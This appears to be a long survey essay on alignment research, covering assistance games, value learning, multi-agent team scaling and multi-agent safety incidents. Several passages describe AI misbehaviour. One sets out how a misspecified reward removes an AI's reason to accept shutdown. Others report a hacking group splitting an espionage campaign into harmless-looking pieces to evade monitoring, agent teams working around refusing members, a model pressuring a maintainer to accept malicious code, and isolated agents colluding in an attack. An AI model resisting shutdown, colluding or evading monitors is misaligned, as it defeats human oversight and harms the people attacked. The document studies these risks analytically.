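In simulation, where lava made up 5% of the new maps, the robot reliably avoided lava if its sensors could identify it. It still did well with only 50 raw sensor readings when nobody had told it that lava existed. It did much worse if a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The robot then had to find a reward function on the raw readings that matched behaviour planned from the classifier's labels, and also work out how far to trust it.

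Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge three limits of their method. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid a pot of gold as well as lava, so they expect asking the designer to be important. The true objective also has to be among those the robot considers. Finally, the method assumes that the designer's errors are independent and random, whereas real designers tend to repeat the same kind of error.

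### Whether behaviour can reveal what people want

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, object that no amount of watching people is enough to infer what they want. Suppose that a manager always buys the cheapest gloves. She may want cheap gloves and be good at getting them. She may want expensive gloves and be very bad at getting them. Or she may not care, and sort the list by price out of habit. Each explanation fits all her purchases. Scientists normally choose the simplest explanation that fits the data, but Armstrong and Mindermann claim that simplicity won't identify the right one when the person may be irrational.

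The usual reply is that people work out what others want all the time, by relying on assumptions such as that hardly anyone wants to run out of gloves. The objection therefore rules out learning values from behaviour alone, but not from behaviour plus good assumptions. Shah took roughly this position. He accepted that every assumption will be wrong somewhere, which makes finding the "one true utility function" look infeasible, but he thought an AI could plausibly learn some values about as well as people do.

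That would be good enough for buying gloves, but much less reassuring in a system that acted on its conclusions in situations where no human has practice guessing what others want.

### When a wrong model removes deference

The off-switch result assumes that the AI has the right kind of uncertainty. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) constructs scenarios in which a programmer's mistake in the reward function removes the AI's reason to obey a shutdown command.

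This could happen in the earlier example if the programmers believed that the action could be worth only +10 or +2, with probabilities of 60% and 40%, when in fact it is worth −10. The AI calculates that acting is worth 6.8. It gains nothing by waiting, because the human should say yes in both of the cases it considers. If she errs even 1% of the time, waiting is slightly worse than acting. If she does press the switch, the AI can only conclude that she made a mistake.

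This is a serious problem, since people most need an off switch when the programmers have made an error. Carey wants systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, for example that one small, verified part of the program works, even if the rest of the AI's beliefs are wrong. A developer could combine the two approaches by giving an AI well-judged uncertainty and also a shutdown mechanism that doesn't depend on it. But the result about assistance games supports a weaker conclusion than its admirers hoped for, because such a game gives an AI a reason to accept correction only to the extent that its makers foresaw how they might be wrong.

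### Values that may not fit one utility function

Assistance games also assume that *θ* can represent what a person wants. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that it can't, partly by relying on David Hume's point that facts about what people do never establish what anyone ought to do. The record of someone choosing A over B looks the same whether the choice came from a deep conviction, a passing mood, a wish to fit in or a misunderstanding. Assistance games try to avoid this problem by assuming that the human has a utility function and estimating it, but Spizzirri replies that this assumption is itself a claim about values.

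He thinks the claim is false, because of Isaiah Berlin's argument that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. A utility function puts every outcome on one scale. If Berlin is right, there are no correct weights for an AI to discover, however long it watches. An AI could list the options that no other option beats on every value, but it would still have to choose one of them.

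Berlin's view is influential but far from settled. The clinic manager, like the AI, has to choose between conflicting values without a common measure. An AI could return the hard cases to her. Spizzirri is right that asking a human about every decision doesn't scale, but most routine purchases, such as gloves, don't involve a conflict between values like liberty and mercy.

His third argument, which is more specific to AI, is that a capable system changes the world in which its developers defined its values, and so changes what the words in their definition mean. He objects to any specification that has stopped changing, though he accepts that a fixed one is often adequate for a limited tool that people monitor. The criticism also applies to assistance games as they are normally defined. The AI keeps learning which value of *θ* is right, but *θ* itself never changes, and the list of possible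 values is also fixed, so the AI cannot revise it.

The difficulty increases when there are several humans. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies an AI that works for a group whose members want different things. Theorems about voting suggest that the members may have reason to mislead it. The finance director on the clinic's board might claim to hate the expensive gloves more than he does, to pull the compromise his way. The paper explores whether people would mislead the AI less if pretending also hurt them. In its game, the humans first choose for themselves and live with the results. Then the AI takes over and maximises the sum of their payoffs. The director will exaggerate less if he has to use bad gloves for a month to make his point.

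### Whether language models make an explicit model unnecessary

Assistance games were proposed before people could tell a machine what they wanted in ordinary English. Language models have since learned from enormous amounts of text in which people hint, misunderstand and correct each other. A current model doesn't need a formula to infer that a manager who wants to keep costs down would still hate to run out of gloves. Shah anticipated this possibility, arguing that a system good enough at imitating people would learn how people interpret one another without anyone stating an assumption. He thought the same would be true of *debate*, a training method in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge.

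This may be the most damaging objection, because someone who raises it can accept everything Shah said about interpretation and deny only that anybody has to write it down.

The reply is that training reintroduces a model of the human. Most developers use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people compare an AI model's answers and the developer trains it to give answers they prefer. This assumes that the answers people prefer are better, which is a crude model of the human. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes two consequences. Training may reward deception, because an answer can fool the people who judge it. And because they judge one reply at a time, the AI has little reason to ask a question now so that it can give a better answer later.

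A language model could also understand exactly what the manager wanted and still give her the answer that people like her tend to approve. An assistance game addresses this problem because its reward depends on what she wants rather than on what she approves. But this works only if somebody can calculate that reward during training, and the original difficulty was that nobody could write down what people want.

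### Building houses in Minecraft

Until recently, assistance games could be solved only for toy problems with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one in the video game Minecraft with more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals. Only the human player sees the blueprint of a house, but both the human and an AI assistant can place and break blocks. Each correct action earns 1 point and each incorrect one loses 1 point.

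A standard learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, because most of its guesses early in training were wrong. *AssistanceZero*, which extends the AlphaZero system that mastered Go and chess, separates guessing from acting. A neural network predicts what the human will do next and which block belongs in each place, and a search program uses these predictions to plan. A simulated human building alone took 200 actions and completed about 71% of the house. With the assistant, the simulated human took 158 actions and the pair completed about 80%, with the assistant building 27% of the whole house.

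Laidlaw and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant only for its own correct blocks, which made learning easier. They warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant might learn to stop the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

Their most useful result for this debate is a test of human models. They recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions and compared several models with what the people did:

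| Human model | Error in predicting people building alone (lower is better) | House completed after 3 minutes | After 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy reward-seeker, close to the standard model | 12.23 | 79% | 99% |
| Reward-seeker that plans ahead | 6.85 | 82% | 100% |
| Imitation of recorded players | 1.89 | 9% | 41% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 1.98 | 26% | 75% |
| Real people | – | 25% | 80% |

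The models that assumed people pursue their goals nearly optimally built much too fast and predicted individual moves badly. Pure imitation predicted moves well, but its small errors accumulated and it built too slowly. Combining the two came closest to how real people behaved, and the assistants trained with the combined model also worked best with the other human models. Even for a task as simple as copying a blueprint, the standard assumption of near-optimal behaviour described people poorly, and researchers got a better model by learning most of it from data.

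Laidlaw and colleagues then tested the assistant with real players, who rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5. An assistant trained to imitate an expert helper got 1.7, and a human expert got 4.0. Players especially liked that the assistant learned from corrections. If it had built a wall too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. The comparison would be more informative if it included an assistant trained with full RLHF, but the researchers saw no sensible way for people to rate single moves such as a step to the left.

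The researchers had the blueprint, which was complete, consistent and fixed, so they could score every block. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest how the method might carry over to language models. One model would play a human with a written task, the assistant would have to find out the task by talking to it, and another model would check whether the task had been done. For programming, hidden tests could check the work, which would reward the assistant for fixing bugs the user hadn't noticed. This extension is still a proposal, and because a language model would serve as the human model, the assistant would learn to help people only as well as that model imitates them.

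### Teaching an assistant in one move

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show that some assistance games are much easier to solve than others. They start with a flaw in robots that take people's actions literally. A human and a robot are building one of two shapes from four blocks, two of which are already stacked. The human will place the next block and the robot the last one. Shape A needs both of these blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

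Suppose the human wants A, and the robot initially gives A a probability of *b*. She puts her block at the side. A literal robot reasons that she would certainly do this if she wanted A, and would do it half the time if she wanted B. By Bayes' rule, its new probability for A is 2*b* / (1 + *b*). If *b* is 20%, the new probability is only 33%, so the robot puts the last block on top and builds the wrong shape. The human could not have prevented this, because putting her own block on top would have ruined A immediately. The robot would reach the same conclusion if it considered her perfectly rational. The same thing happens whenever *b* is below one third.

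A *pragmatic* robot considers why she didn't do something else. If she wanted B, she would do better to put her block on top, because that would rule out A and leave her no worse off. Since she put it at the side, the robot infers that she wants A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that in games where people can signal their goal this way, which they call *action-separable*, one round of such reasoning gives the best possible result if both players are fully rational.

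The result depends on the human knowing the convention. Earlier researchers worried that a robot that expects people to teach will misread those who don't, and the example supports this concern. Suppose 20% of people want A, 80% want B, and the robot knows this.

| | People choose their move as a signal | People who want B place their block at random |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot builds the right shape | 80% | 80% |
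| Pragmatic robot builds the right shape | 100% | 60% |

The pragmatic robot does worse with people who aren't signalling, because it builds A for half of those who want B. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer that it still leaves people in control, since anyone who learns the convention can get either shape. A person who wants A can't get it from the literal robot, whatever she does. They seem right that this matters more over time, because people learn. But the pragmatic approach moves some of the work of alignment from the developer to the user, who has to find out how the machine interprets her actions. Their test used only the block-building example, and few real tasks are likely to have a free signal for every goal.

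### People who adapt

The pragmatic robot relies on people changing their behaviour to suit it, but people also change in ways that developers don't want. Jaques, a co-author of the critique of solipsistic training, argued in a 2026 conference talk that current safety training fails because it treats users as static. Jaques's *LLM Safety is a Multi-agent Problem* describes users as agents who respond to whatever the model does. Someone who wants instructions for a bomb and gets a refusal will try another wording. If the model has learned to refuse a fixed list of requests, that person can keep trying until they find a wording that gets past it.

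Her remedy is to train the model against an attacker that also keeps learning. She reports large practical gains and says that the procedure can produce a provably safe model. Such a proof covers real users only to the extent that they resemble the attackers in the game it describes. Training this way is still better than assuming that users never react.

Users with no bad intentions adapt as well. Jaques argues that language models distort how people write and communicate, and attributes this to the same failure to consider how users change. In *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) reviewed over 400 papers, mostly published between 2019 and January 2024, and found that alignment research often treats the problem as static and one-way. They propose *bidirectional alignment*, which involves studying how people adjust to AI as well as fitting AI to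 people. This includes helping people understand, criticise and work with AI systems, though how well supervisors do this in practice is a separate question.

Shen and colleagues call the second half of their framework "aligning humans to AI", by which they mean something like teaching people to drive. The phrase is unfortunate, since it could also describe a company that trains its customers to want what its product does. But the framework makes it harder to ignore that the human's goals may change. They note that researchers use "alignment" for at least six targets, including a person's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. A clinic manager's instruction is fixed once she has typed it, but her preferences may change after a year of working with the assistant, partly because of the assistant itself.

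In Spizzirri's example, developers train an assistant to get the user's consent before it does anything important. Over the years the user comes to trust it, partly because trusting users are easier to help. The assistant still asks every time, but she begins to approve things she would once have refused. In an assistance game with a fixed *θ*, her approval can only be evidence about what she wanted all along. To treat it as a possible effect of the assistant's behaviour, a developer would need a human model in which wants can change, and would have to decide whether the assistant should serve what she wants now or what she wanted before she started using it.

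## Whether advanced capability sits in one system or in many

Researchers can partly measure what divides people who prepare for one dominant system from people who expect a patchwork AGI. The patchwork view becomes more plausible if teams of agents can do things that the best single model can't do for the same money, and less plausible if each new model can match the previous year's teams. The answer also depends on how closely matched the leading developers are, and on whether thousands of copies of one model count as many systems or as one.

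### Teams and single agents on the same budget

A team usually uses more computing power than a single agent, which might do just as well if it could use as much. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to hold this constant. They took nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave teams and single agents the same tools, the same prompts and the same overall limit on computation. A single agent could therefore take more steps than any one member of a team. They tried four kinds of team:

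- *Independent*: the agents work separately, and a program joins their answers together without comparing them.
- *Centralised*: an orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results.
- *Decentralised*: the agents debate with each other in rounds until they agree.
- *Hybrid*: there is an orchestrator, but the agents can also talk to each other directly.

They ran 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. Averaged over the models, the results were:

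| Task | Success rate of one agent | Best reported change with a team | Worst reported change with a team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks, such as system administration | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software problems | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

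The changes are relative, so +81% means centralised teams completed 63% of the financial tasks instead of 35%. The average change across all tasks and kinds of team was −0.3%, but the large gains all came from financial analysis. Excluding those tasks, the average would be a loss of roughly 15%.

The likely reasons appear in the records of individual runs. In the financial tasks, one agent could read regulatory news while another went through company filings and a third looked at operations, all at the same time. A single agent worked through the sources one after another and covered less. In Minecraft, a single agent could craft a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting the wall. A centralised team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. The first two jobs were pointless, since looking up the recipe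 took no time and every agent could already see the inventory. The messages between the agents then used up the budget.

Teams therefore seem to do well when a job divides into parts that depend little on each other, like the work of Drexler's chemist and accountant. A job's difficulty alone is a poor guide to whether a team will do well. Kim, Gu and colleagues rated the complexity of each set of tasks from 0 to 1, giving financial analysis 0.41 and Minecraft 0.42.

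They also report a ceiling. Once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time, adding agents tends to make things worse. In their statistical model, the main effect of a larger team is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236*P*,

where *P* is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. This is zero when *P* = 0.040 / 0.236 ≈ 0.17, which they convert to a success rate of about 45%.

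The ceiling is less certain than this suggests. The 95% confidence interval for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the ceiling could be well below the average or well above it. The paper calls the ceiling its most robust finding, but the term for it fails the paper's strictest test. The result that passes is only that performance is generally better on tasks where single agents do well. The software and command-line tasks give the ceiling some support, since the 45% rule held in 15 of 16 cases there.

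If the ceiling is real, it should matter more as models improve. The models in this study date from 2025, and a stronger model will exceed 45% on more of these tasks, so a team would help on fewer of them. But people can always try harder tasks, where even the best model usually fails, and the patchwork hypothesis is about those tasks.

The comparison may also have favoured the teams. Single agents and centralised teams both succeeded about 46% of the time overall, but the single agents had about three times as many successes per thousand *tokens*, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The teams therefore used more tokens, so the budget was probably a limit that single agents often didn't reach.

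### What teams gain by spending more

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes the engineering behind Claude's Research feature, in which a lead agent sends several others to search in parallel. According to ZenML's *Building Production Multi-Agent Research Systems with Claude*, a team of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 agents beat a single Opus 4 by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research tasks. The system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and token use explained 80% of the variation in performance.

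This makes it hard to attribute the whole gain to teamwork. In the study by Kim, Gu and colleagues, the best teams gained only 9% on web research when budgets were matched, though the models and questions were different. A team may still be a practical way to use that many tokens, because a single agent can only process a limited amount of text at once. That may be reason enough for a company to use a team if it cares more about the quality of the answer than the cost.

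Bigger teams also spend more of their effort on communication. Kim, Gu and colleagues estimate that a team of *n* agents needs about 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)<sup>1.724</sup> turns. A single agent took about 7 turns, and the formula predicts 69 for six agents and 157 for ten, though they tested at most nine. One of Google's weaker models did best in teams of seven, while debating teams of a stronger one did best with fewer agents.

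A newer study, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), found that teams of agents building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent when they had about eight agents. This is weak evidence that eight is a good number, because dividing a job among more agents reduces each one's share even if the total work doesn't shrink, and the total number of tokens kept rising as teams grew.

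Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the collective intelligence of AI systems may grow with the number of agents and the density of their interactions, if there is enough computing power. That computing power could be very expensive.

The patchwork hypothesis expects agents with different skills and tools, so none of this tests it directly. Kim, Gu and colleagues gave every agent in a team the same tools and usually the same model. In a small trial of 13 mixed teams, those with an orchestrator did 12.6 percentage points worse on average than teams using only the stronger model. Mixed teams that debated did 2 points better, largely because of their stronger members.

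In mixed teams with an orchestrator, strong workers mattered more than a strong orchestrator. This is weak evidence that adding a cleverer orchestrator would not suddenly make a whole network general. It doesn't show what agents could do together if each had access that nobody can combine with the others', as with the bank's agent and the hospital's.

### Errors at handoffs

Small errors add up over a long task. If a job takes ten steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, the whole job succeeds about 60% of the time (0.95<sup>10</sup>). If a checker catches and repairs half the errors, each step succeeds 97.5% of the time and the whole job succeeds about 78% of the time.

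The same arithmetic applies to one agent working alone, so it isn't by itself an argument against teams. A team is at a disadvantage if handoffs add errors. Suppose each of the nine handoffs loses something important 2% of the time. The success rate then falls from 60% to 50% without a checker, and from 78% to 65% with one. The team with a checker still does better than a single agent without one, but a single agent can also check its own work.

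Checkers make mistakes too. One that spoiled 2% of the good steps would reduce the success rate from 78% to 64%, and one that spoiled more than about 2.6% would reduce it below the 60% expected without a checker. Catching half the errors may also be optimistic. In the study by Kim, Gu and colleagues, teams whose members checked each other's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents. A checker that caught this share of the errors at each step would raise the success rate from 60% to only 67%.

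They also report that independent teams amplified errors 17-fold, compared with about 4-fold for centralised teams. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, rather than how often teams fail. Failure rates differed much less, with independent teams failing at 63% of their tasks and single agents at 53%.

MAST, a classification that Mert Cemri and colleagues published in 2025, lists 14 ways in which teams of language-model agents fail. They fall into three groups: poor specification of the task or the agents' roles, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking of the results. Kim, Gu and colleagues built on it to compare kinds of team. An orchestrator helped most with errors caused by forgotten information, reducing their rate from 16–25% to about 8%. The rate of coordination failures was 1.8% in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid ones, where agents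 talk directly as well as through an orchestrator. The direct communication seems to have caused more confusion than it prevented.

### Debate inside one model

A single model may get some of the benefits of a team. Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue that these models do well partly because this text resembles a conversation between people who disagree. Two of them, James Evans and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, also co-wrote the essay predicting that the next leap in intelligence will be social.

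Researchers gave 8,262 problems to several models and used another model to look for conversational behaviour in the answers, such as raising questions or contradicting an earlier idea. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was about 35 percentage points more likely to ask and answer its own questions than DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built on the same base, after adjusting for text length.

The judging model might have been finding speakers who weren't there. Kim, Lai and colleagues tested it on transcripts of 1,196 human debates without the speakers' names. Its estimates of the number of speakers were fairly accurate, with a correlation of 0.86. This shows that the model can count real speakers, but not that it would find only one speaker in the notes of a person thinking aloud.

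An experiment on a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1 provides stronger evidence. The researchers found a *feature*, a pattern of internal activity, that appears when someone in a conversation expresses surprise with a word like "Oh!". They then had the model play Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Amplifying the feature raised the model's accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, and suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

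Most of this gain seems specific to surprise. Amplifying a random conversational feature helped only about 4 percentage points more than amplifying a random non-conversational one. Surprise also made the model check its results much more often, which may partly explain the gain. By their estimate, though, checking and similar habits account for only about a fifth of the effect.

They also trained a small model by rewarding it for correct answers in the right format. It began to question and contradict itself more, although the reward did not depend on this. Starting with examples of dialogue made training faster. After 40 steps, a model started on dialogues solved 38% of the puzzles, compared with 28% for one started on monologues about the same problems. In a second family of models, the figures after 150 steps were 40% and 18%. These were small models on simple tasks, and the first model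 eventually caught up without any such examples.

Kim, Lai and colleagues decline to say whether such text is a discussion within a simulated group or one mind imagining a discussion. The answer matters less for where capability sits, because all the voices use the same weights and the developer can train, test or switch them off together. Kim, Gu and colleagues count a model that reflects on its own work as a single agent, because all the decisions come from one place. The experiment supports the idea that disagreement helps with thinking, but it weakens the argument that advanced AI needs many systems, since one model can supply the disagreement.

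### What one model can do alone

The patchwork hypothesis also depends on single models remaining uneven in ability. Tomašev and colleagues cited a three-hour limit on software tasks as evidence, but METR has since estimated at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Both figures are *time horizons*, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes half the time. METR's estimate is a lower bound because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

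However, completing a task half the time is a low standard for a worker. If a model with a 16-hour horizon were equally likely to fail in every hour of work, it would complete five-hour tasks about 80% of the time. It would reach 99% reliability only on tasks that take a person less than about 14 minutes. Real failures are less regular than this, but an operator who needs reliable work should expect the model to handle only tasks much shorter than 16 hours.

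A long horizon on software tasks also doesn't show that a model is good at everything else. Kim, Gu and colleagues compared each model's score on a general intelligence index with its average success when working alone on their six sets of tasks. The correlation was 0.45, so the index accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in success between models. OpenAI's models averaged 46.5% on financial analysis, compared with 28% for Google's and Anthropic's, but Anthropic's did better than average in Minecraft.

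These were 2025 models, and newer ones may be more even across tasks or may score higher on all of them. Unevenness also helps a patchwork only if the agents have different weaknesses. The differences between companies' models suggest that combining them could have helped in 2025, though the mixed teams gained little.

### How close the leading developers are

Many agents can run on a few companies' models. If a million agents ran on three models, each of the three developers could change or withdraw a model that hundreds of thousands of them depended on. Calling this economy a patchwork would correctly describe the many agents doing the work, but it would be misleading about the three developers' power over it.

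The size of the leading company's advantage matters more than how long it has been ahead. A useful measure is how long the second company takes to reach the leader's current level. If that takes only a few weeks, the lead isn't decisive, even if the company has been first for years. Companies that keep trading first place are probably close together too. The gap between the leader and the best *open-weight* model, whose weights anybody can download, also matters. If it is short, the leader can't keep a new ability to itself for long.

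Public scores cover only released models, so they give an incomplete answer. The models behind Anthropic's acceleration were unreleased, so its lead could be larger than it looked from outside, or smaller if other companies were holding back better models of their own.

### When a fleet of copies is one agent

Anthropic's 30,000 agents on one internal platform could count as 30,000 systems or as one, and the choice greatly changes any estimate of how distributed AI is. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) defines a *collective agent* without counting machines. A group qualifies if treating its joint actions as one agent's rational pursuit of a goal successfully predicts what the group does.

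To make this exact, they compare two causal models of the same situation. The detailed model includes every member of the group, and the simple one replaces the group with a single decision-maker. A rule *τ* translates outcomes from the detailed model into the simple one. A second rule, *ω*, translates interventions, which are changes that somebody makes to the members' behaviour or their surroundings. The simple model is a valid summary if, for every intervention *y* that *ω* covers,

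P<sub>detailed</sub>(*τ*(*V*); *y*) = P<sub>simple</sub>(*V′*; *ω*(*y*)),

where *V* and *V′* are the outcomes in the two models. In other words, someone can make the change in the detailed model and translate the result, or translate the change and let the simple model predict the result, and the answer has to be the same.

The group is a collective agent if the single decision-maker in the simple model always does what is best for some goal in the circumstances. This condition alone is too easy to meet, because even a rock does what is best for a goal that scores every outcome the same. An agent is therefore called non-trivial only if its behaviour also changes with its circumstances.

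Their main example is a common design for AI systems that learn from rewards. One part, the critic, is trained to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring. The other part, the actor, chooses the action with the highest prediction. Suppose action A brings a reward of 3 and action B brings 7. The critic learns to predict 3 and 7, and the actor chooses B. If somebody changes the environment so that A brings 10, the critic's predictions change and the actor switches to A.

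Neither part is trying to get the reward, but together they behave like one agent that is. This matters for safety because the pair has an incentive to manipulate the situation that produces the reward, and a standard analysis of each part alone does not detect it.

Collective agency can also be a matter of degree. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, voting on how much to pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the results by treating each country as one agent. When each country adopted the median vote, this method reduced the prediction error by 89% compared with assuming the changes had no effect. When each country let a randomly chosen citizen decide, the method's predictions were 9% worse than that assumption. The citizens were the same in both cases, so whether a country behaved like an agent depended on how it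 combined their choices.

This suggests that identical weights are neither necessary nor sufficient for a fleet to be one agent. Suppose two copies of a model buy supplies for two clinics, and the first copy has reserved the last box of gloves. The box is worth 3 to the first clinic and 1 to the second, until an emergency at the second clinic raises its value there to 10. The first copy gives up the box if the copies form one agent that maximises the total benefit, but keeps it if each copy works only for its own clinic. Tomašev and colleagues note that a collective may have less internal misalignment if its members are copies of one model, but this may not hold if the copies have different operators.

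To apply the definition, somebody has to intervene on the group and choose which goals to consider, and almost any behaviour fits some goal if enough goals are allowed. The mathematics describes agents that have settled into stable responses to each other, so it doesn't cover how they get there or agents that never settle. Jørgensen and colleagues mostly assume that each agent responds as well as it can to what the others do, and they leave other kinds of reasoning, which may matter for interacting copies, to future work. They haven't yet tested the method on language models, though they suggest using it to look for collusion between AI debaters.

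Under certain technical conditions, a group provably can't be a non-trivial agent if each member would keep the same policy no matter how the others or the environment changed. But developers usually want agents that adapt, so this result will often be little help in ruling out collective agency.

### Results that would settle these questions

A better comparison of teams and single agents would use current models, match the resources each side actually uses, and increase those resources in stages. If single agents stopped improving while teams kept improving across many kinds of task, the teams would have a capability that one model lacks. If a single agent did as well with the same increased resources, the team would be only one way of using them. A test of the patchwork hypothesis should also include specialist agents from different developers in the teams and give the single agent all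 of their tools.

The patchwork hypothesis also depends on whether a group of agents or a single model reaches AGI first. To find out, researchers would have to test both on the same tasks, including long ones outside software, and require reliability well above 50%.

To find out whether one developer is pulling ahead of the others, an outside evaluator would need the kind of access METR had at Anthropic, but at several companies. It would have to run the same tests on their best unreleased models every few months. If one developer's lead, measured in months, kept growing, that would support preparing for one dominant system.

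A company could run the glove test on its own fleet of copies. It would change what is at stake for some copies and see whether the others adjusted to benefit them without being told to.

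## Whether safe agents make a safe group

Developers mostly test AI models one at a time, so people who deploy a team of agents have to assume that the results carry over to the team. A safety property *composes* if a group has it whenever every member has it. For example, if none of a clinic's purchasing agents ever pays an unapproved supplier, the team never pays one either, so that property composes. A daily spending limit doesn't, because ten agents that each spend at most $1,000 a day can spend $10,000 between them.

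Refusing to do harm is harder to classify, because an agent may behave differently when other agents are present. Suppose an agent was always tested alone and refused every time to break into a computer. If it would also refuse when fifty other agents urged it on, its refusal composes. If it wouldn't, the group is unsafe even though each member passed. People can call this a failure of the group or a fault in each agent that the tests missed, and much of the disagreement is about which description is more useful.

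In August 2026, Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, argued for the Cooperative AI Foundation that safety often doesn't compose. A group may be hard to correct or monitor even if each member is easy to correct and monitor, and it may have dangerous capabilities that no member has. He relies mainly on three incidents:

- A hacking group known as GTG-1002 used a team of Claude agents for espionage.
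- OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately joined forces to attack another company, Hugging Face.
- During a security test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 pressured the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Copies of the model also coordinated across test runs.

Earlier papers had also argued that safe agents don't guarantee a safe group. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, applied this claim even to teams in which one organisation controls every agent. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, supported it with imagined cases, such as an electricity grid with AI traders, and added that bad behaviour by individual agents needn't produce a bad result overall.

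Incidents and experiments are better evidence, but only if the interaction between agents helps explain the outcome. It helps to ask whether one agent alone would have done the same, and whether the agents were well aligned to begin with.

### A harmful task in harmless pieces

In 2024, Erik Jones and colleagues showed that someone can get harmful results from individually safe models by splitting a task among them. The group GTG-1002 did something similar on a larger scale. According to Anderson, it had Claude divide an espionage campaign into tasks that looked harmless, which other Claude agents carried out. Anthropic disclosed the campaign in November 2025. Its monitoring had failed because the harm was spread across many agents.

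A single agent given the whole plan would probably have refused. The agents that each did a piece may have behaved well, given what they knew. The agent that divided up the work presumably knew more, so its behavior is harder to excuse.

However, the interaction between the agents explains less than it seems to, because the hackers divided the work themselves and could have given the same pieces to one chatbot in separate conversations. The weak point was judging each piece by itself. Anderson cites later work by Makins and colleagues, who found that monitoring agents one at a time fails against this kind of attack. He knows of no current monitoring that works differently. Some newer Claude models have stricter filters meant to block every request in the most dangerous fields, which should make splitting up a task less useful there. Anderson thinks other fields may remain exposed.

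### The same model alone and in a team

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied teams of agents that nobody was trying to misuse. They gave 12 jobs to single agents and to teams running on the same model, and reported their main results for Claude Opus 4.1.

In ten of the jobs, a consultancy wrote a business plan in a situation that resembled a real case in which a US federal agency took action against a company. One client, for example, was a regional bank that wanted a larger market share and higher profits, goals that Countrywide Financial had pursued through discriminatory lending. In the other two, a software team wrote a program, one to recommend news articles and one to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. False articles attracted more views, and treating a patient cost eight times as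 much as discharging one, so the software that did best on the business measure would also do harm.

Another model graded the business plans from 1 to 7 on how closely they followed the principles that Anthropic trains Claude on. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams. They also refused more often, and refusals got perfect scores, but they were still 2.27 points ahead when the researchers excluded refusals. For a plan to expand a social media company, single agents averaged 6.53 and teams 3.41. People who rated 74 of the plans without knowing who had written them found the same kind of gap, though their ratings agreed only moderately with the model's (a correlation of 0.57). The teams' plans were better as business plans.

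The records suggest two causes. Agents with a narrow part of the job lost sight of the ethical limits on the whole job, and when one agent refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and carried on. If five agents each independently refuse a certain job half the time, all five will refuse it only once in 32 times on average (0.5<sup>5</sup>), so a team that works around refusals behaves much like its most willing member. Simply having agents review the work did not close the gap.

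This is better evidence than the espionage case that agents that behave well alone can behave badly as a group, because single agents behaved fairly well and no attacker was involved. But profit and ethics conflicted by design in these jobs, and the teams were better at making a profit. A single agent that pursued profit just as successfully might have been equally unethical. Researchers could test this by comparing the ethics of single-agent and team plans with the same business score. An operator who replaces one agent with a team gets worse behaviour whichever explanation is right.

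Shen and colleagues also tested Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, and don't claim that every model shows the gap.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent received a program with a known weakness and had to use that weakness to retrieve a piece of text called a flag. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once and meant to keep them isolated from each other.

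*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed account of what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts, some of them millions of tokens long. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

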